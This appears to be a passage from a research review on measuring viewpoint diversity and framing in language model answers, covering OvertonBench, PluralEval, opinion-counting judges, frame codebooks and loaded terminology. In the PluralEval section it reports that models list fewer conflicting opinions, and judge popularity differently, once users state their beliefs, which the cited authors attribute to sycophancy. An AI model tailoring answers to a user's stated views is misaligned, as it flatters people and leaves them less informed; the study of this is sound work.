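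The test also departs slightly from its own definition. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a view as covered if most of its holders feel represented, but they apply the threshold to the group's average rating. If five people rate an answer 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, three feel fully represented, yet the view counts as missing because the average is 3.8, below the threshold of 4. The team also tried thresholds from 3.6 to 3.9, but none above 4. The top three models stayed the same across these thresholds, while the order below them shifted.

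### Scores for eight models

Poole-Dayan and colleagues summarise the scores as 0.35 to 0.41. Their detailed results, adjusted for each question's difficulty, range from 0.350 to 0.417 and average 0.39.

| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted | 15 political questions | 45 PRISM questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
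| Llama 3.3 | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would give an average score of 0.169, and every model scores higher. Covering just the largest group on each question would give 0.524 on the weighted measure, and only DeepSeek V3 scores higher. The models therefore often fail to satisfy even the people who hold the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more in large groups, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

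The team also pooled the models, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers satisfied its holders. Pooled coverage was 0.69, or 0.77 when weighted. Even across all eight answers, almost a third of the viewpoints were poorly represented. That share may be higher in reality, since a small group rating eight answers has more chances to produce a 4 by luck.

Two answers with the same unweighted score can have very different weighted scores. On climate policy, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each covered one of four viewpoints, for an unweighted score of 0.25. But o4-mini covered the majority's support for regulation and had a weighted score of 0.80, while Maverick covered a minority's view that policy should also protect the economy and had a weighted score of 0.05.

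The ranking depends heavily on the questions. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the PRISM questions, while o4-mini came first on the political ones and second from last on PRISM. o4-mini had the highest score in the smaller workshop version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which had 100 participants and 30 questions, but lost that place once the benchmark included questions about family, work and religion.

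Sixty questions and eight models are enough to show that coverage was low in general, because every model scored far below 1 on both sets of questions. A detailed ranking would need more data, since six of the eight models scored between 0.384 and 0.404, and only Gemma differs significantly from the average on the main measure. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report 48 comparisons between a model and the average, across both measures and all the sets of questions. Twelve have a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce only two or three, so some of the differences are real. The clearest is o4-mini's lead on the weighted political score.

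The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The 45 PRISM questions are a mix that includes "Are there aliens?" and a request for tactful ways to recover a £100 loan from a friend. A high average on such questions is weak evidence about how models answer questions on abortion or immigration.

### Neutral answers and broad answers

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with perceived slant for seven models, using slant measurements by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall on the same 15 political questions. The correlation between perceived neutrality and coverage was −0.41, so the more neutral models tended to cover fewer viewpoints. The second most slanted model in the slant study, o4-mini, had the best coverage on these questions.

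Seven models are too few to show whether there is a trade-off between coverage and perceived neutrality. A standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, which includes a strong trade-off, no relation and a moderate positive relation. The slant data also omit DeepSeek V3, which had the lowest coverage on these questions. A trade-off is plausible, because an answer that treats several views fairly may seem slanted to readers who compare it with a blander one. The model o4-mini did badly on neutrality and comparatively well on coverage, so a slant score cannot substitute for a coverage score.

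### A model judge in place of participants

Recruiting 1,208 people for every new model would be slow and expensive, so the team tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. For each prediction, Gemini received the participant's written view and their ratings of the other seven answers to the same question. On the political questions, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of the participant's seven other ratings as the prediction was off by 0.70, so Gemini added little beyond those ratings.

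The main result is an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the scores from human ratings and those from the judge, where 1 means the same order. The team replaced one model's human ratings with the judge's predictions, recalculated the scores, and repeated this for each of the eight models. Each recalculated ranking therefore still used human ratings for seven of the eight models, which limits how much the order could change.

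A harder test is to rank all eight models by their published scores. The judge's ranking then has a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. This is mostly because of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge placed first, with a predicted score of 0.329, and the participants placed seventh, with a score of 0.226. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge overrated Claude, and they recommend using the judge only as a first filter before a human study. It is imperfect even as a filter, since its top four models included three of the participants' top four, and its top two included only one of their top two.

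The team used the judge to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok 4 received 0.348, GPT-5.1 received 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro received 0.188, the lowest score of any model in the study. The judge's score for Claude was off by 0.10, so the 0.021 gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 is too small to be meaningful. Gemini's low score is harder to attribute to such an error. The judge alone can't extend the benchmark to new questions, because it needs real people's views and ratings as examples.

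### Claims from crowd discussions

Researchers can also build a reference set from opinions that people have already published. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called PluralEval and a dataset called WildSCOPE, which contains about 1,200 Reddit threads. The threads come from forums on economics and politics, and from one where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly.

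PluralEval first breaks each comment into atomic claims, each expressing a single opinion. For example, if somebody asks whether it was wrong to skip their sister's wedding, a commenter might reply that the sister had been cruel for years but deserved more notice. The reply contains two claims, one excusing the absence and one criticising how the person handled it. The method groups similar claims from the whole thread and summarises each group as one opinion. A model judge then identifies which of these opinions a language model's answer includes.

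Mundada and colleagues found that coverage falls when users reveal their beliefs. If the person in the example adds that family loyalty is overrated, the model lists fewer opinions that conflict with this belief. They measured the effect in threads with many contradictory opinions, where a model has the most to leave out. They attribute this effect to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user.

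A related experiment gives an idea of the size of the effect, although it measures judgments of popularity and not coverage. Mundada and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 two opinions from the same thread and asked which had more votes. They report in their replies to peer reviewers that, on the forum about personal conflicts, the model was right 77.4% of the time when the user expressed no belief and 71.2% when the user did. So a stated belief affected both which opinions the model listed and its judgment of which were more popular.

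Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka go further and argue that the main failure of current assistants is sycophancy, and that insufficient coverage is not the problem. OvertonBench is evidence against the second claim. Its models were given only the questions, with no information about participants' views, and still covered only about two in five viewpoints, though sycophancy can reduce coverage further.

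PluralEval also tests an unusual request, asking each model to list several possible opinions, such as ten, in one reply. Someone who just asks "Was I wrong?" will probably get fewer opinions, so a good score shows what a model can produce on request rather than what it offers by default. One reviewer wanted a test of ordinary single answers, which Mundada and colleagues left for later work.

Another reviewer asked for evidence that higher scores match what people perceive as pluralism. The researchers replied that a person would have to know all the opinions in a thread to judge this. OvertonBench asks people only about their own view, which avoids this problem but requires a large panel for every set of answers.

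### Coverage and validity

A model can raise its coverage by listing everything it can think of, including opinions that hardly anybody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of an answer's viewpoints that belong to the reference set. If *A* is the set of viewpoints in the answer and *R* is the reference set:

coverage = |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|

validity = |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*A*|

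The symbol ∩ stands for the viewpoints that both sets contain, and the vertical bars for the number of viewpoints in a set. Researchers in information retrieval call these measures recall and precision, and PluralEval uses them under those names.

Suppose an answer on the death penalty lists five views, three of which are in a reference set of six. Its coverage is 3/6 = 0.5 and its validity is 3/5 = 0.6. If the model adds seven more views, including the missing three, coverage rises to 6/6 = 1, but validity falls to 6/12 = 0.5 because six of the twelve views are not in the reference set.

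Repetition can distort both numbers. If two of the three matching views in the original answer make the same point about deterrence in different words, the answer contains four distinct views, two of which match. Coverage is then 2/6 = 0.33 and validity is 2/4 = 0.5. Wu and Bodhwani recommend removing such duplicates before counting.

Low validity can also result from an incomplete reference set. Suppose one of the two unmatched views is that executions deny prisoners the chance to repent, and that some people hold this view but none of them took the survey. Adding the view to the reference set would raise the answer's coverage to 4/7 = 0.57 and its validity to 4/5 = 0.8, without any change to the answer.

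OvertonBench has no measure of validity. An unsupported view lowers a model's score only if it annoys participants enough to reduce their ratings.

### Which views belong in the reference set

OvertonBench does not apply the minimum level of support that Sorensen and colleagues suggested, and its algorithm can treat one person as a group. It found 13 viewpoints on gay conversion therapy. The best model, o4-mini, covered five, which together accounted for about 87% of participants. The remaining 13%, about eight people, held the other eight viewpoints, so each of those had a single holder.

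That answer scored 0.38 unweighted and 0.87 weighted. It left out most of the 13 positions, so o4-mini did poorly if each one deserves a hearing, but it did well if a short answer doesn't need to include the views of isolated individuals. The published averages combine questions like this one with others where the missing groups are large, and a reader can't tell the two kinds apart without the results for each question.

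Because each question has few participants, which rare views enter the list also depends on chance. If 1% of Americans hold a view, there is about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) that nobody in a random group of 60 holds it. For a view held by 5%, that chance is about 5%, so OvertonBench can find most views with that much support. If one person with a rare view does take part, that view may count as much as the majority's in the unweighted score.

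Weighting views by support reduces the influence of these accidents, but a model could then omit every position held by fewer than one person in twenty with little effect on its coverage score. This would be a problem for questions about small minorities, whose own view of a policy may be both rare and especially relevant.

One reviewer of PluralEval objected that its method treats an opinion from a few Reddit comments much like a far more popular one, even though the Overton window refers to what a public accepts. Mundada and colleagues, who wrote PluralEval, replied that researchers on language models now use the term for the whole set of reasonable answers, regardless of how many people hold each. Both uses are legitimate. An unweighted score suits readers who want to know what can be said about an issue, while a score weighted by popularity suits those who want to know what other people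 think.

Popular support is also a bad guide to truth. OvertonBench includes a PRISM question about which conspiracy theory is likely to be true. The reference set consists of whatever the participants believe, and a model earns coverage by making them feel represented, so it might lose points for explaining why a popular theory is false. Weighting does not help, because it gives the most credit for the theory with the most believers. On questions that are partly factual, a coverage score needs a separate check on the evidence, or it will reward false balance.

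Experts can't always settle the facts neutrally either. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 factual claims on which sources disagree from Wikidata, the database behind much of Wikipedia. The right answer depends on whose authority a reader recognises. None of the four models they tested reliably acknowledged such disputes, and letting the models reason first made the results worse overall. A rule that allows for disagreement about values but requires one answer about facts would exclude all these disputes.

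People from many countries wrote the PRISM questions, but only Americans supplied the viewpoints and ratings. An answer that scores well on OvertonBench therefore covers American opinion, which may not be the opinion its reader needs to understand. For example, one question asks whether children should look after their parents in old age. In a country where most people regard this as a basic duty, the main disagreement may be about which child should do it, and a list drawn from American replies could easily omit that.

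Researchers have hardly begun to study coverage by country or subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that state both a pluralistic goal and the people whose views define success. Only four of them concern Overton pluralism, and none of the four compares countries or tests coverage of the views within a particular subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani suggest varying the reference set by group, so that a model could have, for example, one coverage score for the views of older Americans and another for those of younger ones.

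A list drawn from Reddit has a different bias. One reviewer pointed out that the site's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform. The votes used to measure an opinion's popularity come from the same users. On a question about childcare, for example, PluralEval might count an argument common among mothers as rare, or omit it.

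### Whether model judges can count viewpoints

Even a perfect reference set is of little use if the judge can't recognise the views in it. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill on texts that contain a known number of opinions. The researchers took 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics from Kialo, a debate site where users arrange short arguments for and against a claim, and had GPT-4o rewrite each opinion five times as a Reddit-style comment of about 100 words. They then joined several rewrites into one paragraph, so a text could contain, for example, eight passages but only four opinions.

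In one such paragraph about schools and mental health, four passages argue that schools harm pupils by enforcing conformity. Two others argue that teachers can notice early signs of distress, and the last two each make a separate point. The paragraph therefore contains four distinct points, but models typically give a much higher number.

Twelve models each counted the opinions in 500 paragraphs. The best, QwQ-32B, gave the exact number for 36.2% of the paragraphs, GPT-4o for 29.2%, and the worst model for 6.4%. Nie and colleagues examined the 47 paragraphs that all twelve models got wrong. In 71.5% of these errors the model counted too many opinions, and in 24.6% too few. These paragraphs were the hardest, so the proportions may differ for other errors. The researchers conclude that models often mistake a change of wording or style for a new opinion.

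People also found the task hard, giving the exact number only 44% of the time. Their average error was 1.01, slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini's 0.94, though Nie and colleagues write that people beat every model by a clear margin. When people miss the official count this often, part of the difficulty must lie in deciding what makes two opinions distinct. For example, Kialo lists "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" and "Trophy hunting benefits local communities" as separate opinions, but a reasonable person might treat both as the claim that hunting brings in useful money.

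Models did much better when they had a list to choose from. In a second task, they read one rewritten passage and picked the opinion it was based on from a list of all the opinions on the topic. The best model was right 85.4% of the time, and people were right 90.6% of the time. Most models chose the correct side of the debate far more often than the correct opinion. A judge with a good list is therefore likely to recognise that an answer supports trophy hunting, but it may misidentify the argument the answer makes.

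PluralEval's judge, which works from a list, makes a similar kind of error. On a sample of 100 decisions, split evenly between matches and non-matches, it agreed with human raters 80% of the time. Chance would give 50% on such a sample, so Cohen's kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. In most of the disagreements, the judge accepted an opinion that was on the same subject as the listed one but differed slightly from it. This leniency makes coverage look higher than it is. Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons between models are still sound because the judge is equally lenient with all of them. This argument would fail if some models write more vaguely than others, since a vague sentence can resemble several opinions.

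When a judge counts one opinion as several, the effect on a coverage test depends on when it happens. If the judge splits an opinion into three while compiling the reference set, a model that omits that opinion loses three points instead of one. If the judge splits opinions while reading an answer, with no reference set to match them against, an answer that repeats itself in different words will look diverse. The second error is more dangerous for a developer who trains a model to raise its coverage score, because training could reward the model for rephrasing the same argument.

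The models that Nie and colleagues tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer judges may count opinions more accurately. Researchers can easily check this by giving a judge paragraphs with a known number of opinions before using it on real answers. They would still have to decide whether helping conservation and helping the neighbouring villages count as one reason to allow trophy hunting or two.

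## Framing: how an answer defines and describes a disputed category

An answer can include every argument in a reference set and still take a side by how it defines the people it discusses, such as who counts as a "refugee". Counting arguments for and against misses this because it treats the question itself as settled. For example, people who disagree about trans athletes in women's sport often disagree first about who is a woman. If an answer assumes one side's definition, the other side's main point looks like a misunderstanding, however many of that side's arguments the answer includes.

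News coverage can have the same weakness. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, describes the American debate before the Gulf War, in which reporters covered two options: war soon, or sanctions first and probably war later. Each option had its own facts and advocates, but both sides shared one account of the problem, as in Baden and Springer's example of the factory closure. American elites also tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait.

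Entman describes framing as emphasising some aspects of an issue in a way that can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy. For a category such as disability, all four depend on how a text defines it. Suppose a blind man can't book a train ticket online. If disability is a medical condition, the problem is his eyesight, the cause is a disease, nobody is to blame, and the remedy is treatment. If disability results from a society building things for only some bodies, the problem is the website, the cause is its design, the company has treated him unfairly, and the remedy is a law on accessibility. An answer that gives three arguments for funding eye surgery and three against uses only the medical definition.

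### A worked example: definitions of gender

Coding for definitions can catch this. In the following invented example, a user asks two models who should compete in women's sport. Researchers first list the main definitions of gender, each in words that its holders would accept:

- **Sex:** "A woman is an adult human female, and a man is an adult human male."
- **Identity:** "Your gender is your own lasting sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither, and nobody else can overrule it."
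- **Social role:** "Sex is a fact about bodies. Gender is what a society expects of people because of their sex, and those expectations can change."
- **Performance:** "Gender is something people do, in how they speak, dress and act, and not something they are underneath."
- **Creation:** "God made men and women different and complementary, and our bodies show us which we are."
- **Community role:** "Our people have always recognised more than two genders, each with its own place among us."

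Answer A reads: "Women's sport is for everyone who identifies as a woman, so the question is whether trans women keep an unfair advantage. Supporters of inclusion argue that hormone treatment removes most of it and that exclusion isolates a small group. Opponents argue that height and bone structure do not change and that other women may lose places in finals. Some opponents also believe that sex alone makes someone a woman."

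Answer B reads: "Women's sport is for females, so the question is whether to make an exception for males who identify as women. Supporters of an exception argue that hormone treatment removes most of their advantage and that exclusion isolates a small group. Opponents argue that height and bone structure do not change and that women may lose places in finals."

A coder marks a definition as assumed if the answer relies on it in its own voice, attributed if the answer presents it as someone's view, and omitted otherwise.

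| Definition | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | attributed | assumed |
| Identity | assumed | omitted |
| Social role | omitted | omitted |
| Performance | omitted | omitted |
| Creation | omitted | omitted |
| Community role | omitted | omitted |

The two answers give the same four arguments about advantage and exclusion, two on each side, so counting arguments doesn't distinguish them. Yet someone who holds the identity definition would find Answer B slanted from its first line, and someone who holds the sex definition would feel the same about Answer A. An assumed definition should not count towards coverage, because the reader never learns that it is one view among several. Answer A therefore covers one definition of six, and Answer B covers none. If both answers opened with "People disagree about whether sex or identity decides who is a woman", both would cover two, even with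 the same four arguments.

Some of these codes require judgment. Answer B mentions males who "identify as women", which a coder might count as attributing the identity definition to somebody. The table lists that definition as omitted because the phrase reports how people describe themselves without telling the reader that many people think identifying as a woman makes someone a woman. An omission is also not always a fault. The performance definition gives little guidance on who may enter a race, so researchers might restrict the list to definitions that would change the answer.

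Researchers who study gender in language models also have to choose a definition. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) defines gender as a socially constructed category and avoids the words "male" and "female", while *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) follows the philosopher Judith Butler in treating gender as something people do. Most earlier work was less explicit. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) cites a survey of 176 articles on gender bias in language technology, more than 93% of which treated gender as having two categories.

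Hafner and colleagues tested how 16 models connect gender with sex. They gave each model openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and measured the probability of endings that included "a man", "a woman" and "nonbinary". Most models linked men and women to the corresponding sex characteristics, and larger models did so more strongly. Some models gave random nouns a higher probability than words such as "genderqueer". Most models also associated transgender and gender-diverse people with mental illness.

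The study starts from Butler's theory and treats the link between gender and sex as a harm, but someone who holds the sex definition would call that link accurate. The probabilities also can't show which definition a model relies on, because most people with high testosterone are men under either the sex or the identity definition. A model that used only the identity definition should still assign a higher probability to "a man" as the ending. The low probability of words for gender-diverse people is stronger evidence of a gap, since random nouns make no sense in those sentences under any definition.

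### The Policy Frames Codebook

Definitions are one part of framing, and researchers have measured the other parts for longer. Before 2014, most of them wrote a new list of frames for each issue, which made it hard to compare the framing of issues such as immigration and smoking. In *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014) set out to follow frames as they spread from one issue to another. Their 15 categories could apply to any policy and include economics, morality, fairness, legality, security, health, cultural identity and "other".

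*The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) used the scheme to label thousands of American newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. Nineteen undergraduates did the labeling over several rounds of about 100 articles each. In each article, they highlighted every passage that suggested a frame and then chose one primary frame for the whole article. In later rounds, they met weekly to discuss the pairs of frames they most often confused.

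Two students labelled a *Denver Post* editorial about immigration. They marked exactly the same passages as economic, but one also saw a frame of limited capacity where the editorial mentioned extra pupils and patients. In the opening paragraph, critics call for laws to limit migration. One student labelled this paragraph a policy proposal and the other labelled it public opinion, and both readings are reasonable.

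Agreement on the primary frame of immigration articles rose significantly between the first and last stages of the project. The guidelines and most of the students also changed over that time, so training may not be the only cause. Agreement on exact passages stayed low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.08 and 0.23. Card and colleagues consider that measure too harsh, since they gave little guidance on where a passage should start or end. They also keep disagreements in the data, because different readers may see different frames in the same article.

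The current version of the scheme, Boydstun, Card and colleagues' *Policy Frames Codebook* (2020), defines the primary frame as the one the audience is most likely to remember. It codes tone separately, so an article with an economic frame can either favour or oppose immigration. This separation makes the scheme suitable for measuring viewpoint diversity.

But a general codebook can also settle disputes about categories implicitly. Under its rules, a reference to seeking asylum counts as a legal frame, while a mention of refugees counts as health and safety. Two descriptions of the same family could therefore get different codes, depending on whether the writer calls them asylum seekers or refugees. Any statement that marriage is a union between a man and a woman counts as a moral frame, although some people who say this think they are stating a legal or linguistic fact. Researchers studying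 a contested social category need a list of definitions, like the one for gender, in addition to the general frames.

### From codebook to frame distribution

To apply a codebook to language models, researchers ask each model the same questions many times, have people label a sample of the answers, and check how well those people agree. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement that chance would produce, *D*ₑ:

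α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Suppose two coders choose different primary frames for 20% of the answers, and random labelling at their combined rates would produce a difference 70% of the time. Alpha is then 1 − 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.71. If alpha is too low, the team rewrites the confusing definitions and the coders label a fresh set of answers. Once the coders agree well enough, a model judge can label the same sample, and the team compares its labels with the coders' before using it to label the rest.

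Recent studies of political texts offer good practices for these steps. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives people and models substantively identical instructions, so that differences in their labels don't come from differences in the task. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of parliamentary speeches about AI and work, withholds the speaker's party and the researchers' hypotheses from the model judge. A judge of chatbot answers should likewise not be told which company's model wrote them.

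The codebook can come from theory or from the texts. *Meeting the Coming Wave* took its broad categories from theory and had human coders refine them on difficult cases. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) describes how two researchers read 100 news articles and built a list of frames specific to the issue. A list taken from the texts fits them better but, like any reference set drawn from a single source, it can't include what that source omits.

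The result is a frame distribution, the share of a model's answers with each primary frame. Here is an invented one for 100 answers from each of two models to the question of whether a rich country should admit more refugees:

| Primary frame | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 80% | 30% |
| Legality | 10% | 20% |
| Morality | 10% | 20% |
| Security | 0% | 15% |
| Cultural identity | 0% | 15% |

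The effective number of frames, which is 1 divided by the sum of the frames' squared shares, is one way to summarise a distribution. For Model X, this is 1 / (0.80² + 0.10² + 0.10²) = 1.5, and for Model Y it is 4.7. Model X uses three frames, but a user who asks once will probably get the economic one.

Each answer has only one primary frame, so the shares of primary frames add up to 100% and leave out any other frames an answer uses. If every answer from Model X began with costs and then discussed duty, law and culture at some length, its readers would be better informed than the table suggests. Researchers should therefore also report how often each frame appears anywhere in an answer, with shares that can add up to more than 100%. Neither figure measures how much weight an answer gives each frame.

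In an early application to language models, *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Bang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separately measured the content and style of text about political issues from eleven open models. Two models can discuss the same aspect of abortion, for example, while one uses much harsher words about the people involved, which a frame distribution would not show. Measuring tone alone would not show whether the models discuss different aspects of the issue.

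Some researchers try to avoid codebooks. In *Perspective Dial*, Kim, Mau and Vesey (2025) used examples they had labelled by hand to train a model to place texts with similar perspectives close together in a mathematical space. The method worked well for fans of two rival football clubs. But on opinion pieces about the 2024 US election, new left-leaning texts were on average more similar to the right-leaning examples (0.62) than to the left-leaning ones (0.53). Kim and colleagues suggest adding more training texts. With a codebook, a reader could at least see which rule had produced the mistake.

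### Checking the choice of words

A single word can frame an issue. Researchers can test for this by replacing a loaded term in a question with another term for the same people and comparing the answers. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test ten models on contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. One version of a question might refer to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants", with both about the same policy.

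The swap reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with open weights and 4.2% for the three closed models. Most of the closed models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna when it had to choose from a list of options. Reversals were rarer when models wrote freely, at 9.8% for the open models and 1.2% for the closed ones. The free-writing results are less certain, since the rate for the open models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which judge scored the answers.

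Immigration, the usual example of loaded vocabulary, showed the smallest effect, with an average shift in stance of 0.28 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.10 for Gaza and 1.01 for gun control. However, the test measures only the stance of a reply, not its vocabulary. A model would pass if it gave two users the same policy view but repeated "illegal immigrants" to one and "undocumented migrants" to the other, even though each user would see their own description of the category confirmed. A check on framing should also record which term the model uses in its reply.

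Editors make similar checks on the wording of a finished text. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) turned interviews with senior experts into written rules for judging whether an answer about the news is neutral. Each rule has passing and failing examples and explicit substitution or removal tests. The rules depend on the type of request. If a user's question contains a pejorative description or a false premise, the answer must correct it without overcorrecting. If the user asks for one side's case, the rules treat making that case as neutral and refusing as a failure of neutrality. Other rules cover asymmetric attribution and answers that call an issue nuanced to disguise a one-sided account.

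A substitution test can reveal slant by swapping the words used for each side. One invented example is "Campaigners explained that people seeking asylum need homes, while critics claimed that illegal migrants take them." Swapping the verbs and the names gives "Campaigners claimed that illegal migrants need homes, while critics explained that people seeking asylum take them." Both sides hold the same positions in each version, but the change in wording shifts the slant from the campaigners' side to the critics'. In a removal test, an editor deletes a word such as "so-called" and checks whether the sentence has lost any information.

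Goldfarb and colleagues had two experts independently apply the rules to about 160 answers. The experts' agreement (alpha) was 0.72, just above the target of 0.67, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.83. The model judge matched the experts' final verdicts well, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.86. These figures measure agreement on one overall verdict of neutral or not neutral, not on whether an answer used loaded words.

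When the two experts disagreed, a senior expert decided. If experts still disagreed for deep reasons, a larger group tried to agree and then voted. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that this can erase meaningful ambiguity, and that a different panel might have set different standards. Both risks are greatest with contested categories, because people rarely notice that a word is loaded when it matches their own definition. A panel whose members mostly held the identity definition of gender might pass Answer A and fail Answer B.

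### Categories without a neutral name

Replacing a disputed term with a description works best when both sides agree on the facts and differ only in attitude. Almost everybody accepts that some immigrants lack legal permission to stay, so "people without legal permission to live here" will satisfy many readers who object to "illegal" or "undocumented". Usage is unsettled even in this case, and the *Policy Frames Codebook* uses "illegal", "undocumented" and "unauthorized" for the same group.

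No phrase is neutral when the sides disagree about what the category is. "Sex assigned at birth" suggests to some readers that a doctor made a decision, when they believe the doctor observed a fact. "Biological male" suggests to others that a trans woman is really a man. A longer description such as "a person with XY chromosomes who lives as a woman" still puts one feature first and may offend both sides. For this reason, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that their paired terms are not strictly equivalent. Each term can carry its own assumptions, which are part of the political signal that the swap tests.

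Members of a group may also disagree about what to call themselves. Some disabled people prefer "people with disabilities", which puts the person first, while others prefer "disabled people" because they think society disables them. In India, the official term "Scheduled Castes" describes a legal status, while "Dalit", which many members of those castes use for themselves, refers to their oppression. An answer that uses "Dalit" therefore endorses a claim of oppression that the official term leaves out.

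The most common term can seem neutral just because it is familiar. Entman, citing the sociologist William Gamson, notes that once a term such as "affirmative action" is widely accepted, anyone who uses a different one risks losing credibility or confusing the audience. A model trained on text will tend to pick up the dominant term and the framing that comes with it. An answer can avoid endorsing a term by explaining who uses it and why, but the explanation is probably worth the extra length only when the term is part of the dispute.

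### Variety within a group

Naming a group's view can also wrongly suggest that the group has only one. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how much variety models portray among people in the same group. Wang and colleagues told four models, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of someone with each of 16 American identities. The identities were based on race, gender, age and disability, and some were combinations, such as Black women.

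The questions included what it is like to be a member of the group in American society and what the person thinks about political issues such as immigration. The team collected 100 answers from each source for each group and compared the models' answers with those of 3,200 human participants. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they did not belong to.

The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. The study divided the answers to each question into five categories, for example by how hard a life they described. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five across 100 answers. Part of the difference may come from the method, because people categorized their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorized the models' answers. But the models' answers also varied less in their wording and in the numerical representations of their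 meaning, and neither of these measures depended on GPT-3.5.

Models asked to speak as a non-binary person often described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns, as if every non-binary person used "they". One participant wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns." Another asked who "qualifies" as non-binary. The models' answers left out this disagreement among people in the category about who belongs to it.

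The models' answers also tended to resemble outsiders' imitations of a group more than its members' own answers. On the question about life in America, Wang and colleagues compared four models' answers with those of members and imitators, using six measures of similarity. Answers in the voice of a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons, and those in the voice of a non-binary person in 16. The figure for a White person was 23, so the problem isn't limited to minorities. Because the six measures overlap, these counts are weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments would be. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see the faces of people at the border, as a sighted person might when imagining a blind person's political views.

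Wang and colleagues tried to restore variety by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, and its answers still varied less than people's on three of the four measures. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer to what members of the group wrote, but differences remained.

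The team ran these models in the summer of 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to continue in any model trained to produce the most likely text, because this training rewards a group's typical answers over its unusual ones. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024) reports a further inequality, in that models give the least varied portraits of groups with less social power.

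The study tested models playing a role, whereas most users ask questions in their own voice. An ordinary answer can treat a group as uniform in a single phrase, such as "non-binary people feel that" or "the disabled community believes". Coders who record only whether an answer attributes a view to somebody would give such a phrase full credit. A more careful codebook would have them record whether the answer attributes the view to the whole group or to some of its members, and whether it mentions anyone in the group who disagrees.

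## Emphasis: space, order and dismissal

An answer can define a disputed category fairly, include arguments from both sides and still favour one side through emphasis. If asked whether schools should drop uniforms, a model might spend two paragraphs on how uniforms reduce bullying and help pupils concentrate, then add one sentence: "Some people feel that uniforms limit self-expression, but pupils can express themselves through art and sport." A test that only checks which arguments appear would count all three equally, although the self-expression argument comes last, gets half a sentence and is immediately rebutted.

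*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) presents a way to measure this kind of imbalance. Poole-Dayan also led the OvertonBench study, which asked people whether an answer represented them. The newer study examines only the text of answers. It measures which arguments are asserted, which remain when space is short, how much space each one gets, which side comes first, and which arguments are raised only to be rejected.

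### A list of 243 arguments

The study's reference set is ArgKP, an IBM dataset described in *From Arguments to Key Points* (Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues, 2020). A professional debater took 28 proposals, such as abolishing capital punishment, and had ten minutes to list arguments for each side. The debater then merged related arguments and kept at most seven per side, without seeing the thousands of short arguments that crowd workers had already written on the same topics.

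The initial list had 378 key points, each a one-line summary of an argument. Annotators matched the crowd's arguments to the key points, and the team dropped 135 that had fewer than three matches. The remaining 243 include 127 that support the proposals and 116 that oppose them.

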